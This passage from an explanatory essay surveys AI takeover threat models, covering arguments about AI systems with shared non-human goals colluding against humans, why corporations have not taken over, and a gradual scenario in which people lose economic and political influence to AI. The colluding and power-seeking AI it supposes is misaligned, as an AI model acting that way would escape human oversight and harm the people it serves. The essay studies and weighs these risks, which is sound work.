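Karnofsky uses similar reasoning to reject the idea that people would be kept safe by a balance of power, in which many companies and governments use their AI systems to keep one another in check. If the systems share goals that differ from human ones and are willing to work together, he argues, the outcome depends on the number and resources of all AIs compared with those of all humans, regardless of who owns the systems.

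AI systems with different goals might have as much reason to compete with one another as to oppose people, and some might report the others' plans. But disagreement among AI systems would not guarantee human control, since the conquistadors fought among themselves and still conquered two empires.

### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace compared AI with corporations because corporations far outdo any individual but have not taken over. People might reply that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. She accepts that these may be good explanations, but then anyone who argues that greater capability would be enough for AI to take over has to show that AI lacks the same limits.

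Jenner and Treutlein argue that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because each one employs only a small share of the world's people, and those employees have different goals and waste much of their effort through poor coordination. They think an extremely well-coordinated corporation could be dangerous, and they expect AI to become more capable much faster than corporations do.

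This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on AI systems growing in number and working together better than employees do. The experiments with teams of agents showed that today's systems often coordinate badly.

Corporations, too, are only partly reassuring examples. The East India Company, a British trading firm, ruled much of India until 1858 with an army of mostly Indian soldiers. Like the conquistadors, it did not need to be stronger than the whole population. Modern companies operate under much more powerful states, and AI systems might too, as long as those states don't come to depend on them.

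### Losing control by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues describe a form of takeover in which people gradually hand over work and decisions to AI because it handles them better or more cheaply, until people can no longer influence what happens to them. This requires no contest with humanity and no planning by any AI, and each system may do exactly what its owner asked.

One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond what they get from voting or choosing what to buy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of that influence, even if they kept the right to vote.

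Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. It can also use its wealth to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded by AI profits might behave similarly. Unlike an oil state, it might not need people to run its army.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious solution, taxing AI companies and sharing the money with everyone, would leave citizens dependent for their income on a government that no longer depended on their work. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A problem in one part of society might therefore weaken the institutions that could otherwise correct it.

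In milder versions of this future, people remain rich but have little say in how the economy develops. In the worst versions, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a path in which widespread use of AI leads to mass job losses, which leave people unable to meet their basic needs. The paper recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, because no single system or event causes the loss of control.

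Comparisons with individuals matter much more in a gradual loss of power than in a sudden takeover. A company that wants to replace an accountant compares the AI with that accountant, not with humanity. If employers replace workers in millions of separate decisions like this, people could lose most of their economic power to systems that never outperformed humanity as a whole. But AI would have to be good enough at nearly every kind of work, including physical work, because people would keep some bargaining power as long as the economy needed them for some essential jobs.

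The commenter who made the comparison with soldiers is less worried about such a future, noting that people already deal with corporations and states that are more capable than they are and sometimes exploit them, yet still live much better than in the Stone Age. One of the writers of the reply to Grace answers that this may be true only up to a point. Companies pursue profit, which often leads them to make things people want, but much more capable systems might find ways to increase profit that leave people worse off.

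The forecast also depends on continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while companies still needed many human workers, people would keep much of the influence that comes from their work. People could also limit AI's role before they lost the power to do so, although Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

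Kulveit and colleagues propose checking whether people are losing power to AI by measuring AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions it makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Wages alone could be misleading, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them.
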